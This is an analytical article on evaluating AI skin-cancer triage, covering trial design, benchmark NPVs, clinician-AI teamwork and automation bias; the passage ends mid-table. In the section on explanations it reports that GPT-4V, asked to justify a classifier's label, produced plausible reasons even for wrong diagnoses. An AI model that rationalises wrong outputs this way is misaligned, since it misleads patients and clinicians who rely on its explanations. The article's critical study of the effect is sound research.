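Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that AI and dermatologists perform equally well. If the AI finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group and dermatologists find 95 of 100 in another, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 84% to 96% for the AI and 91% to 99% for the dermatologists. These overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points worse for the AI to 2 points better, so the study can't rule out that the AI misses 12 more cancers in every hundred. With fewer patients, the intervals would be wider and overlap more, so treating overlap as evidence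 of equivalence would make smaller studies more likely to find the AI equivalent.

In NICE's guidance, the committee's discussion of accuracy concluded that there was no evidence to suggest DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. When discussing how to manage risk, the committee recalled that the evidence suggested DERM would not miss more cancers. The second statement is stronger, and the overlap doesn't support it.

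A non-inferiority trial is designed for this problem. Before it starts, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest loss of sensitivity they would accept. The autonomous pathway passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is better than that limit. Suppose both pathways really have a sensitivity of 95% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The number of cancers needed in each arm is then approximately

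n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 830

The margin is 0.03, and 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 reflects the random variation in the two arms. The 1.96 gives a pathway that is worse by the full margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives a pathway that is truly just as good an 80% chance.

If 6% of referrals are cancer, each arm needs about 13,800 referrals to include 830 cancers, or 27,600 in total. For melanoma alone, at a prevalence of 2.5%, each arm needs over 33,000. If a quarter of lesions are ineligible for the AI and the trial tests only the rest, the 13,800 rises to about 18,400. No single hospital could do this quickly, but English hospitals record about 60,000 outcomes a month on the urgent skin pathway, so 27,600 is about two weeks' worth nationally. A paired study would be smaller, needing about 830 cancers altogether if the two methods missed cancers independently,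 and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable. In 10,000 referrals with 600 cancers, a 3-point loss of sensitivity means 18 more missed cancers. NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. If they are right, dropping it would lower sensitivity by 3 points, the full margin, and the autonomous pathway would fail this trial 39 times out of 40. With a 5-point margin, each arm would need only about 300 cancers, but a pathway with a 3-point loss would pass about one time in four. Patients and clinicians should therefore have a say in the margin before anyone sees the results.

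Verification bias is a particular danger in non-inferiority trials. Cancers that are never discovered aren't counted as misses, so the apparent sensitivity of both arms rises towards 100%. This makes the arms look similar, which can lead to a false conclusion of non-inferiority.

### The 99.8% benchmark

The comparison in NHS England's white paper is neither paired nor randomised. Edge Health reported that DERM ruled out melanoma with an NPV of 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients face to face, and proposed 99% as a target for AI triage. DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics, published the two NPVs under the headline *AI Shown to Outperform Human Experts for Skin Cancer Detection*, but Edge Health claimed only that DERM was at least as good as the published results for dermatologists.

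The DERM figure comes from 33,693 lesions assessed in ten NHS pathways between April 2022 and January 2024. Versions 3.0.1 to 3.0.4 assessed nearly all of them and version 4.0.1 assessed only 586, so the figure provides little direct evidence about the version 5 software now in use. Edge Health pooled 19 published face-to-face studies of dermatologists and obtained an NPV of 98.0%. However, melanoma prevalence averaged 8.1% in those studies, compared with 2.5% in the DERM data, and higher prevalence lowers NPV. Edge Health therefore repeated the analysis using only the two studies with prevalence similar to that in the DERM data, which gave the 98.9%.

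Edge Health was right to adjust for prevalence, but the two studies it used are a weak basis for a national benchmark. Dermatologists in those studies missed 13 of the 47 melanomas, a sensitivity of 72%, compared with the 86.8% that Edge Health found across all 19 studies. Edge Health left out a third study, of 3,372 lesions, because its prevalence of 1.6% was not close enough. Dermatologists in that study missed 4 of 55 melanomas, and adding its raw counts to the other two would raise the benchmark from 98.9% to 99.6%.

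The two sides were also tested differently. The larger of the two benchmark studies, from an American veterans' clinic, included only biopsied lesions, whereas the DERM data included lesions with and without a biopsy and relied partly on clinicians' diagnoses. In the DERM data, a melanoma that both DERM and the clinician mistook for a benign lesion could therefore count as a correct all-clear.

One can adjust for prevalence without discarding 17 studies. The white paper's appendix lists the pooled sensitivity and specificity, from which one can calculate the negative predictive value (NPV) each method would have if 2.5% of lesions were melanomas.

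| | Sensitivity for melanoma | Specificity | NPV at 2.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, face to face (19 studies) | 86.8% | 82.4% | 99.6% |
| Dermatologists, teledermatology (8 studies) | 92.2% | 87.9% | 99.8% |
| DERM | 92.9% | 81.8% | 99.8% |

On this calculation, DERM's lead over face-to-face dermatologists shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2 points, and its lead over teledermatology disappears. This doesn't prove that the three are equally good, because the studies involved different patients, many of them in specialist clinics, and the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in an NHS urgent pathway.

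Even a well-derived NPV can be high mainly because melanoma is rare, as in the invented group. At 2.5% prevalence, discharging every patient unseen would give an NPV of 97.5%, only 2.5 points below that of a perfect tool. A tool with DERM's specificity could miss nearly a third of melanomas and still meet the 99% target.

High sensitivity is harder to achieve by accident, provided it measures the right decision, which here is whether to flag or clear a lesion. DERM's 92.9% sensitivity counts 19 melanomas as missed even though DERM flagged them under another suspicious label. It flagged 795 of the 835 known melanomas in total and would have cleared the other 40, so its sensitivity for this decision was 95.2%. A hospital can compare that figure with its own dermatologists' sensitivity, as long as it has searched just as hard for melanomas in the patients they discharged.

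## When a clinician decides with AI advice

A clinician advised by an accurate AI can still make the wrong decision, either by dismissing a correct warning or by accepting a wrong all-clear. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers need to compare the clinician's decisions with and without it, but few collect both. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found that only 3 of 37 papers on AI for skin cancer diagnosis from 2019, and 3 of 93 from 2023, had tested dermatologists with and without the software.

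### The average gain

Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, searched for studies of clinicians diagnosing skin cancer with AI advice, up to November 2022. They found 12 and pooled the results of 10. With AI advice, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Because both rose, a greater willingness to flag lesions cannot fully explain the improvement. Clinicians with the least dermatology training improved the most.

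| Clinicians | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Dermatology residents and interns | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| GPs, nurse practitioners, medical students and others | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

With AI, the third group performed about as well as dermatologists without it. If these figures held in the invented set of 10,000 referrals with 600 cancers, non-dermatologists using AI would miss 124 cancers instead of 202 and raise about 1,800 false alarms instead of 2,800. Dermatologists using AI would miss 81 instead of 109.

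These numbers are unlikely to hold in a real clinic, because eight of the 12 studies were experiments, mostly with stored pictures, and such tests usually contain far more cancer than a referral queue. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, which describes an AI called PanDerm, includes a more recent example. In its reader study, each batch of ten images contained two melanomas, a BCC and a fourth lesion that was either an actinic keratosis or a very early SCC. People who see a cancer every few pictures may well judge lesions differently from a GP who sees one every few months.

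Some of the gain may also come from looking twice. In nine of the 12 studies, the same person diagnosed each lesion without AI and then again with it, and a second look can help even if the AI adds nothing. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) included a control group that allows for this. Trainee doctors at two Korean hospitals diagnosed 285 suspicious lesions, then either consulted the 2019 version of the AI Model Dermatology or looked at the photographs again. A doctoral thesis from the same project, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (Kim, 2022), reports that the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 46.5% to 58.3% with the AI, and from 46.1% to 51.8% with the photographs alone. The rise with the photographs alone may be due to chance, but if it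 is real, a second look explains nearly half of the rise with the AI.

Sollis and colleagues report a much larger benefit, probably by mistake. They state that AI assistance raised generalists' sensitivity by 28 percentage points, from 64.6% to 92.5%, but these numbers appear to come from a 2024 meta-analysis by Salinas and colleagues that compared clinicians with AI working alone. Sollis and colleagues attribute that meta-analysis's overall sensitivity of 87% to clinicians using the algorithms, whereas *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification* attributes it to the algorithms. The 28 points would then be the gap between generalists and the AI, not the gain from assistance. Sollis and colleagues are also wrong that every study of AI assistance used curated images, since three of the ten that Krakowski and colleagues pooled took place in clinics.

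### Trainees and GPs

Two of those three clinic studies tested Model Dermatology, and its developers took part in both. One was the study with the photograph control. The other was a randomised trial, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Han, Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2022). *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis covering 2003 to 2025, still counts it as the only randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis of skin tumours.

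The trial ran at one hospital in Seoul and included 576 patients with a lesion that they or a doctor found suspicious. Four interns, in their first year after qualifying, and four first-year dermatology residents examined the patients without a dermoscope. For 295 randomly chosen patients, the trainee uploaded photographs to the 2020 version of Model Dermatology and saw its five most likely diagnoses and a malignancy score. The trainees examined the other 281 patients without AI.

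The trainees' first diagnosis was correct in 53.9% of cases with the AI and 43.8% without it. The whole difference came from the interns, who were correct in 54.7% of cases with the AI and 30.7% without. The residents' rates, calculated from the published totals, were about 53% with the AI and 57% without, and chance could easily explain that gap. A few months of dermatology training may therefore have been enough to remove the benefit of this model, at least for naming the exact disease.

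Mistaking one cancer for another matters little in triage, so a 24-point gain in correct diagnoses could mean a much smaller gain in correct referrals. The trial's abstract also does not report a score for the AI alone, so we can't tell whether the interns would have done just as well by copying its first answer. When the AI's top three diagnoses were all wrong, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2%. Krakowski and colleagues note that Tschandl and colleagues had reported similar harm in 2020.

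GPs might gain as much as the interns did, but the evidence from general practice is mainly about the software's performance. In a Swedish primary-care trial from 2024, Papachristou and colleagues tested a smartphone AI for detecting melanoma. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* lists its area under the curve (AUC) as 0.960, which means the AI would give a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion 96% of the time. That is a very good result, but the AUC does not measure how many more melanomas GPs would refer after seeing the score.

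### A team that missed no melanomas

For specialists, the best evidence from a clinic is a single study. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, looked for prospective dermoscopy studies published up to July 2025 and found 11. Only one of them, by Winkler and colleagues in 2023, gave both the sensitivity and the specificity of dermatologists using AI. In that study, 22 dermatologists assessed 228 suspicious lesions, 38 of them melanomas, and worked with a neural network called FotoFinder Pro. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

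| | Melanomas missed (of 38) | False alarms (of 190) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 6 | 53 | 74.1% |
| AI alone | 7 | 21 | 87.7% |
| Dermatologists with AI | 0 | 31 | 86.4% |

The two reviews that report the zero disagree on the assisted dermatologists' sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* gives 100%, and Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues give 91.9%. The lower figure must be a mistake, because no whole number of melanomas out of 38 comes to 91.9%, and the overall accuracy of 86.4% in the same review is possible only if the dermatologists found all 38.

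The dermatologists with AI did far better than the dermatologists alone, but their overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of the AI alone. They found seven more melanomas than the AI alone and raised ten more false alarms, a trade that almost any clinic would accept. Accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed melanoma, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the dermatologists had made the results worse.

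The study is small, though, and finding 38 out of 38 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 91%. The patients also had lesions already suspected of being melanoma, so the result may not apply to everyone a GP refers.

### When two opinions beat either one

Suppose a clinician and an AI each judge whether 100 lesions are cancer. The clinician is right about 75 and the AI about 80. They are both right about 65, so the clinician alone is right about 10, the AI alone is right about 15, and both are wrong about the last 10. If the clinician sticks with every answer on which the two agree, the number of correct final decisions is

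T = 65 + d

where d is how many of the 25 disagreements the clinician settles correctly. The team beats the clinician if d is more than 10 and beats the AI if d is more than 15. Tossing a coin would settle 12 or 13 of them, which is enough to beat the clinician but not the AI. Always following the AI gives d = 15, so the team scores exactly what the AI would have scored without a clinician.

The result also depends on how much the clinician's and the AI's errors overlap. If the AI were right about all 75 lesions that the clinician got right, plus five more, they would disagree on only those five, and the AI would be right each time. The team could then get at most 80 lesions right, even if the clinician settled every disagreement correctly. So a team can beat both its members only if each is right about some lesions that the other gets wrong, and the clinician is good enough at telling who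 is right when they disagree.

The dermatologists in Winkler's study seem to have met both conditions. Alone, they missed six melanomas and the AI missed seven. With the AI's advice they missed none, so the two sets of misses probably did not overlap. They could have achieved this by flagging every lesion that either they or the AI classified as suspicious, but that would have left at least their original 53 false alarms. They ended with 31, so they must have accepted the AI's benign classification for many harmless lesions but not for any melanoma.

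*Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians and AI separately on 172 pigmented lesions that were already due for biopsy or removal at two specialist centres in Australia and Austria. Because clinicians did not receive AI advice, the study does not show how well the two could perform together. The researchers' own algorithm put 74% of the lesions in the right one of seven categories, compared with 73% for specialists and 52% for junior doctors. A second algorithm classified only 61% correctly, although it had beaten experts in an earlier online test.

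The specialists and the better algorithm were nearly tied overall but had different strengths. *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence* (Matin and Dinnes, 2023) breaks the results down by type of lesion. The specialists recognised 34 of the 55 melanomas, compared with 28 for the algorithm, but the algorithm recognised 64 of the 73 ordinary moles, compared with 54 for the specialists. If the algorithm's 28 melanomas were all among the specialists' 34, someone who always chose the right answer when the two disagreed would still recognise only 34. If the two sets overlapped as little as possible, that person would recognise all 55.

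Specialists can't simply trust themselves on melanomas and the AI on moles, because they don't know which they are looking at. The hard case is a lesion that the specialist thinks is a melanoma and the AI classifies as a mole. For triage, a cautious option is to refer the patient if either the specialist's assessment or the AI's output suggests cancer. This adds appointments but doesn't require anyone to know which is right.

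Menzies and colleagues also tested decisions about what to do next, using 5,696 pigmented lesions on 66 high-risk patients. The best version of their AI chose correctly between dismissal, monitoring and biopsy about half a percentage point less often than specialists did, a difference of nearly 30 lesions. Only 18 of the lesions were malignant, so the overall score is very weak evidence about missed cancers. As the next step, Matin and Dinnes asked for studies of how clinicians and AI interact and of the effect on clinical decisions.

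### Where AI and clinicians stand in 2026

On average, AI and dermatologists now recognise melanoma about equally well. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found pooled sensitivity of 80.9% for AI and 78.6% for dermatologists, with specificity around 75% for both. However, sensitivity in individual AI results ranged from 16% to 100%, so the average is of little use to a hospital choosing a product. In the three studies that compared AI and dermatologists on the same lesions, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity.

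All of those AI systems were convolutional neural networks, the same broad type as the 2017 classifier. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also tested newer technology, comparing 652 physicians with an early neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model. Foundation models are trained on a very large and varied collection of images, then adapted to particular tasks. Physicians assessed 100 cases at a time from a set of 1,117, each with clinical and dermoscopic photographs and the patient's details. Luc Thomas, the senior author, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that his team thought most earlier contests had been unfair to humans. They therefore used a test with rare tumours and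 many harmless lookalikes, and persuaded AI researchers to enter their own algorithms.

Physicians with more than ten years of experience chose the correct diagnosis from nine categories in 74.2% of cases. The better version of PanDerm, which used only dermoscopic images, reached 72.2%. It matched physicians with three to ten years of experience and scored higher than those with less than three. The early neural network scored 56.7%, below every group of physicians, including beginners, who scored 59.1%. The trials of AI advice used older models, so they may understate how much current software could help an intern or a GP.

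Deciding whether a lesion is malignant is closer to triage, and the ranking changes on this task. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, PanDerm correctly classified 94% of benign lesions and physicians 65%. PanDerm's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of only about 70%. At the threshold used, it would miss about three cancers in ten, far too many for a system that discharges patients, though a lower threshold would catch more of them. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 65% for physicians as a whole, although the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity.

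Experts and PanDerm also seem to make different mistakes, so a team could do better than either alone. Many of the cancers PanDerm missed were acral, meaning on the hands or feet, according to researchers quoted in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026). They suspect that public training sets contain too few acral melanomas. Physicians also benefit from knowing the patient's history, whereas PanDerm's accuracy fell to 66.3% when it was also given clinical photographs and patient details. A dermatologist who knows these weaknesses has a reason to distrust a benign result for a changing mark on the sole of the foot.

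A beginner is less likely to know when the software is wrong. Someone who is right 59% of the time will usually do better by following software that is right 72% of the time, and can only outscore it by recognising its errors. Thomas describes AI as a safety net for beginners, but his study compared physicians with AI and did not test physicians using it. Because the newer systems are good at identifying harmless lesions, their advice will often be that a suspicious lesion is benign. This could spare many patients an appointment, but the typical harmful error will be that an inexperienced doctor drops a correct referral because of the advice.

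## Why clinicians follow wrong AI advice and how to reduce it

A GP who drops a planned referral because the AI classifies a melanoma as benign has changed a correct decision to a wrong one. Researchers can measure automation bias by counting these reversals, provided they know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

### Counting the reversals

Two rates are needed. The harm rate, H, is the share of correct first judgements that become wrong after wrong advice. The correction rate, C, is the share of wrong first judgements that become right after correct advice. If clinicians only ever change their minds in favour of the AI's answer, the advice changes the number of correct decisions by

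C × (lesions only the AI gets right) − H × (lesions only the clinician gets right)

In the earlier example, the clinician got 75 of every 100 lesions right and the AI got 80. Suppose the clinician now assesses 1,000 lesions with the AI's advice, and switches to the AI's answer for half the lesions that only the AI gets right and for 30% of those that only the clinician gets right.

| First judgement | AI advice | Lesions | Correct after advice | Change |
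|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 650 | 650 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 75 | +75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 795 | +45 |

Accuracy rises from 75% to 79.5% with the software, but 30 patients now get a wrong answer that they would not have got without it. If a study reported only the average, readers would see the improvement but not these new errors.

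Whether those 30 errors look rare or common depends on the denominator. They make up 3% of all consultations, 15% of those in which the AI was wrong, and 30% of those in which a clinician who was initially right received wrong advice. The same problem affects a much-quoted figure from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Average performance improved with AI, but in 7% of consultations experts abandoned a correct first estimate after receiving wrong advice. If experts who were initially right received wrong advice in a fifth of consultations, that 7% would mean they gave in about a third of the time.

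In triage, evaluators should also count changes from "refer" to "discharge" separately from changes from "discharge" to "refer". If the 75 corrections in the example mostly involved harmless moles and the 30 new errors included several missed melanomas, the clinic would make fewer errors overall but be more dangerous for patients.

### Good advice and falsified advice

The best-known test of wrong advice in this field is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020). Its 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 GPs. They sorted dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions into seven diagnoses, in batches of 28 with four images of each diagnosis. They always gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

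The researchers compared four kinds of advice, three of them from the same neural network:

- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the network had picked from a database
- the share of 511 earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

Showing participants the network's seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The earlier raters' votes also improved accuracy, but the single malignancy probability and the similar images did not. Participants spent about 16.5 seconds on each set of similar images, compared with under 5 seconds on the probabilities, and looked at fewer of the images as the test went on.

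In a second experiment with 155 participants, the researchers falsified the advice for some images that the network had classified correctly, rearranging the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came top. Genuine advice had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, but falsified advice lowered it by a median of 6.3 points compared with participants' own first answers. Every experience group lost accuracy, including people with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience, but there were only 14 people in that group, so the size of their loss is uncertain.

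This experiment may understate the problem. A random wrong diagnosis is sometimes absurd and easy for an expert to dismiss. Real classifiers tend to confuse lesions that look alike, so their mistakes are probably more believable. Wrong advice was also fairly common in the experiment, with two falsified images for every seven genuine ones from the main test set. An AI with the error rates of the invented referral group gives a false all-clear about once in 220 benign results. A clinician who has seen hundreds of correct all-clears may well check the next one less carefully.

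### Why following the advice is tempting

Following the AI was usually a good idea, since the network alone was right about 80% of the time on its test set, compared with 63.6% for the participants. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that people need to trust the AI to benefit from it, but that this trust also leaves them exposed when it fails. Automation bias is therefore difficult to remove by telling clinicians to be more sceptical, because they will then reject correct advice too.

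Participants changed their answers more often when they were unsure (37.5%) than when they were confident (14.7%). The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, which is a rough measure. The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their answers and experts changed 14.7%. When the network contradicted them, experts changed their answers 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. The least experienced participants tended to change their answers even when they were confident.

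Participants mostly switched to the network's top diagnosis, and did so more often when the network gave it a much higher probability than their own choice. A wrong diagnosis shown with a probability of 95% is therefore likely to do more harm than one shown with 40%. A hospital should ask the supplier whether the displayed probabilities match how often the AI is right, though even if they do, some diagnoses with high probabilities will be wrong.

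Experts gained nothing measurable from the AI when they were confident. The average change was −0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.8 to 5.4, so a modest benefit is still possible. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. This seems sensible when an expert is sure that a lesion needs removing, but riskier when the expert is sure that it is harmless, because the AI might catch the occasional melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole. The rule is of little use to beginners, who are more often confident and wrong.

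### Lay people and family doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger experiment, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary-care physicians online. It varied the explanation that came with the advice and when people saw it. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The December 2025 preprint and its supplement give the detailed statistics.

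The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of advice. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, a second got a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the AI, a third got similar pictures, and a fourth got a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. In half of the conditions, participants judged the image before seeing the advice. In the others, they first decided with the advice shown alongside the image, then decided again with the advice hidden.

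The lay participants had to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in 12 photographs, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Among people who judged before seeing the AI's advice, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% once they saw it. Accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, an increase easily explained by chance. The advice therefore prevented many false alarms but did not help these people recognise more cancers.

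The effect of wrong advice was large:

| What accompanied the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

In every row, wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it. Average accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, showing only the prediction would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell to about 63%, and the written explanation would stop helping at about 61%.

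People would be more accurate on average with the written explanation than with the bare prediction if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, as any AI worth taking advice from would be. A company that chose its interface by average accuracy would therefore pick the most persuasive version, even though that version misled people most when the AI was wrong.

The AI in this experiment was also "fairness-constrained", meaning it was trained to perform similarly on light and dark skin. Its balanced accuracy differed by 2.1 percentage points between the two, compared with 9.1 for ordinary training. With advice, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin fell from about 3 points to under 2 for lay people, and from 4.6 to 2.9 for physicians. The preprint presents this as a reduction in disparities, but neither change was statistically significant in the supplement's tests.

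### How resistant the physicians were

Accounts of the physicians' results differ. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the physicians caught the AI's errors. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia University's biomedical informatics department agrees that their accuracy held steady, but adds that they became noticeably more deferential if they saw the AI's suggestion first. The data in the preprint are too weak to establish either claim.

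The physicians had a much harder task than the public. They saw photographs without patient history and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Most of the cases were atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. On their own, the physicians listed the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but they were rarely right on these cases even without it. Each physician saw two or three cases with wrong advice. If about half of the 153 judged first, they would have seen roughly 190 such cases in total and got about 22 right unaided. The harm rate measures how often physicians abandon a correct judgement, and 22 correct judgements are too few to estimate it reliably. A GP who can already recognise a suspicious mole would make many more correct judgements that wrong advice could overturn.

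The physicians also left much of the correct advice unused. Their first-choice accuracy rose by 21.5 points, to about 33%, while the AI was right about 79% of the time. The share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere in their list rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so some of them evidently entered the AI's suggestion as a second or third possibility. Xu and colleagues attribute the physicians' resistance to wrong advice to their expertise. General caution towards the AI would produce the same pattern, and it would be worse for patients whenever the AI was right.

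One sentence in the supplement overstates how vulnerable the physicians were to wrong AI advice. It cites a 34.9-point difference between right and wrong advice as confirmation that their performance drops when the AI is wrong. But this figure compares the change in accuracy after right advice with the change after wrong advice, so it would be about the same if physicians gained 35 points from right advice and lost nothing from wrong advice.

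Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is better evidence that experience helps, though their measure of deference has a flaw. They call participants deferential if their final answers were correct only when the AI was right. But a physician who is right 11.5% of the time will usually get all of the two or three cases with wrong advice wrong even if the AI has no influence, so roughly three physicians in four would count as deferential by chance alone.

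The same flaw affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice (among the public, 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others). Less skilled people may well rely more on the AI, as Tschandl and colleagues also found, but the way people were labelled deferential partly selects those who are bad at the task.

For triage, the most useful result would be whether wrong advice changed referrals. The researchers asked the physicians whether each patient needed to see a dermatologist, have a biopsy, both or neither, but the preprint doesn't include results for this question.

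### Explanations

A good explanation should help a clinician spot a bad recommendation, but many cannot because of how they are produced. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a classifier chose the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the picture and the label, and prompted it to list only the reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V produced reasons even when the label was wrong. When the classifier labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry, colour and border, which are all warning signs of melanoma.

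Lay people found written explanations convincing even when dermatologists had rated their quality as low. Physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, and Zewe reports that they did best without an explanation. That difference could be due to chance, so it is weak support for removing explanations from clinical software. Written explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own accuracy, since their confidence matched it better than it did without AI.

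Dermatologists may respond differently, especially to explanations designed for them. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its reasons in words and marks the relevant parts of the image. Compared with an AI that gave no reasons, it increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. According to Xu and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in accuracy. This is concerning because the extra trust applies to wrong advice as well as right.

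*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later eye-tracking study, reports better accuracy too, so explanations may help specialists a little. But average accuracy can rise even when harmful reversals become more common, as the worked example shows. A hospital should therefore ask for results on the cases where the AI was wrong before treating explanations as a safety feature.

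Explanations may be more useful in training than at the moment of decision. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network gave unusual weight to the often sun-damaged skin around pigmented actinic keratoses. They taught this clue to medical students, and the share of these lesions that the students diagnosed correctly without AI advice rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

### Judging first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, but their evidence for this is much less clear than they claim. Participants' final accuracy was practically the same whether they saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. The share classed as deferential was higher when the advice came first, by 8.4 percentage points on average among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who got written explanations. None of these increases was statistically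 significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice doesn't prevent automation bias. Everyone in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment answered first, and the falsified advice still misled them. The lay people who lost up to 21 points had also answered first.

Recording the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's advice is still worthwhile where the workflow allows it. A hospital needs that record to calculate its own harm and correction rates. The software could also use it to send a case to a colleague when a clinician changes from "refer" to "discharge" after seeing the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar, an automatic second opinion when the AI substantially changes an assessment. None of these experiments tested this safeguard, but it would focus the extra review on changes that could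 cause a cancer to be missed.

Clinicians have to take the first judgement seriously. If they know they can change it a few seconds later, they may click anything to see the AI's result. A hospital could check for this by measuring how long clinicians spend on their first answers and how accurate those answers are.

### Showing a risk class

Another proposal is to show "high risk" or "low risk" instead of a named diagnosis. A specific label such as "seborrhoeic keratosis" gives the clinician a ready explanation of the lesion and may encourage them to look for features that fit it. A risk level suggests fewer specific features to look for.

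However, a named diagnosis can expose a mistake. If the AI labels a brown, irregular patch as a vascular lesion, a dermatologist can see that the label is wrong. If it shows only "low risk", the output looks the same as it would for a harmless lesion.

The experiments give little support to either side. Tschandl and colleagues' malignancy probability, the format closest to a risk class, did not improve accuracy. But participants had to choose one of seven diagnoses, and a single probability of cancer could hardly help them tell a dermatofibroma from a mole. The researchers suggest that it might suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. They used only the probabilities for the seven diagnoses in the falsified-advice experiment, so we don't know whether a wrong risk score would have misled participants less.

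Xu and colleagues' lay participants chose only between melanoma and mole, and they still did 14.6 points worse when shown a wrong prediction alone. Simple advice can therefore mislead people with no training. A direct test in clinicians would randomly assign them to see either a diagnosis or a risk class for the same lesions, with some of the advice wrong, and compare how often each group dropped a correct referral.

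### Combining independent judgements by rule

A clinician who never sees the AI's answer cannot be swayed by it. The clinician and the AI can assess the lesion separately, and a rule fixed in advance can combine their answers into a decision.

Suppose such a rule were applied to the invented group of 10,000 referrals, 600 of which are cancers. The AI again has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. Assume that a clinician reading the same images has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, and that the two make their mistakes independently.

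| Clinician | AI | Cancers | Not cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 484.5 | 564 | 46% |
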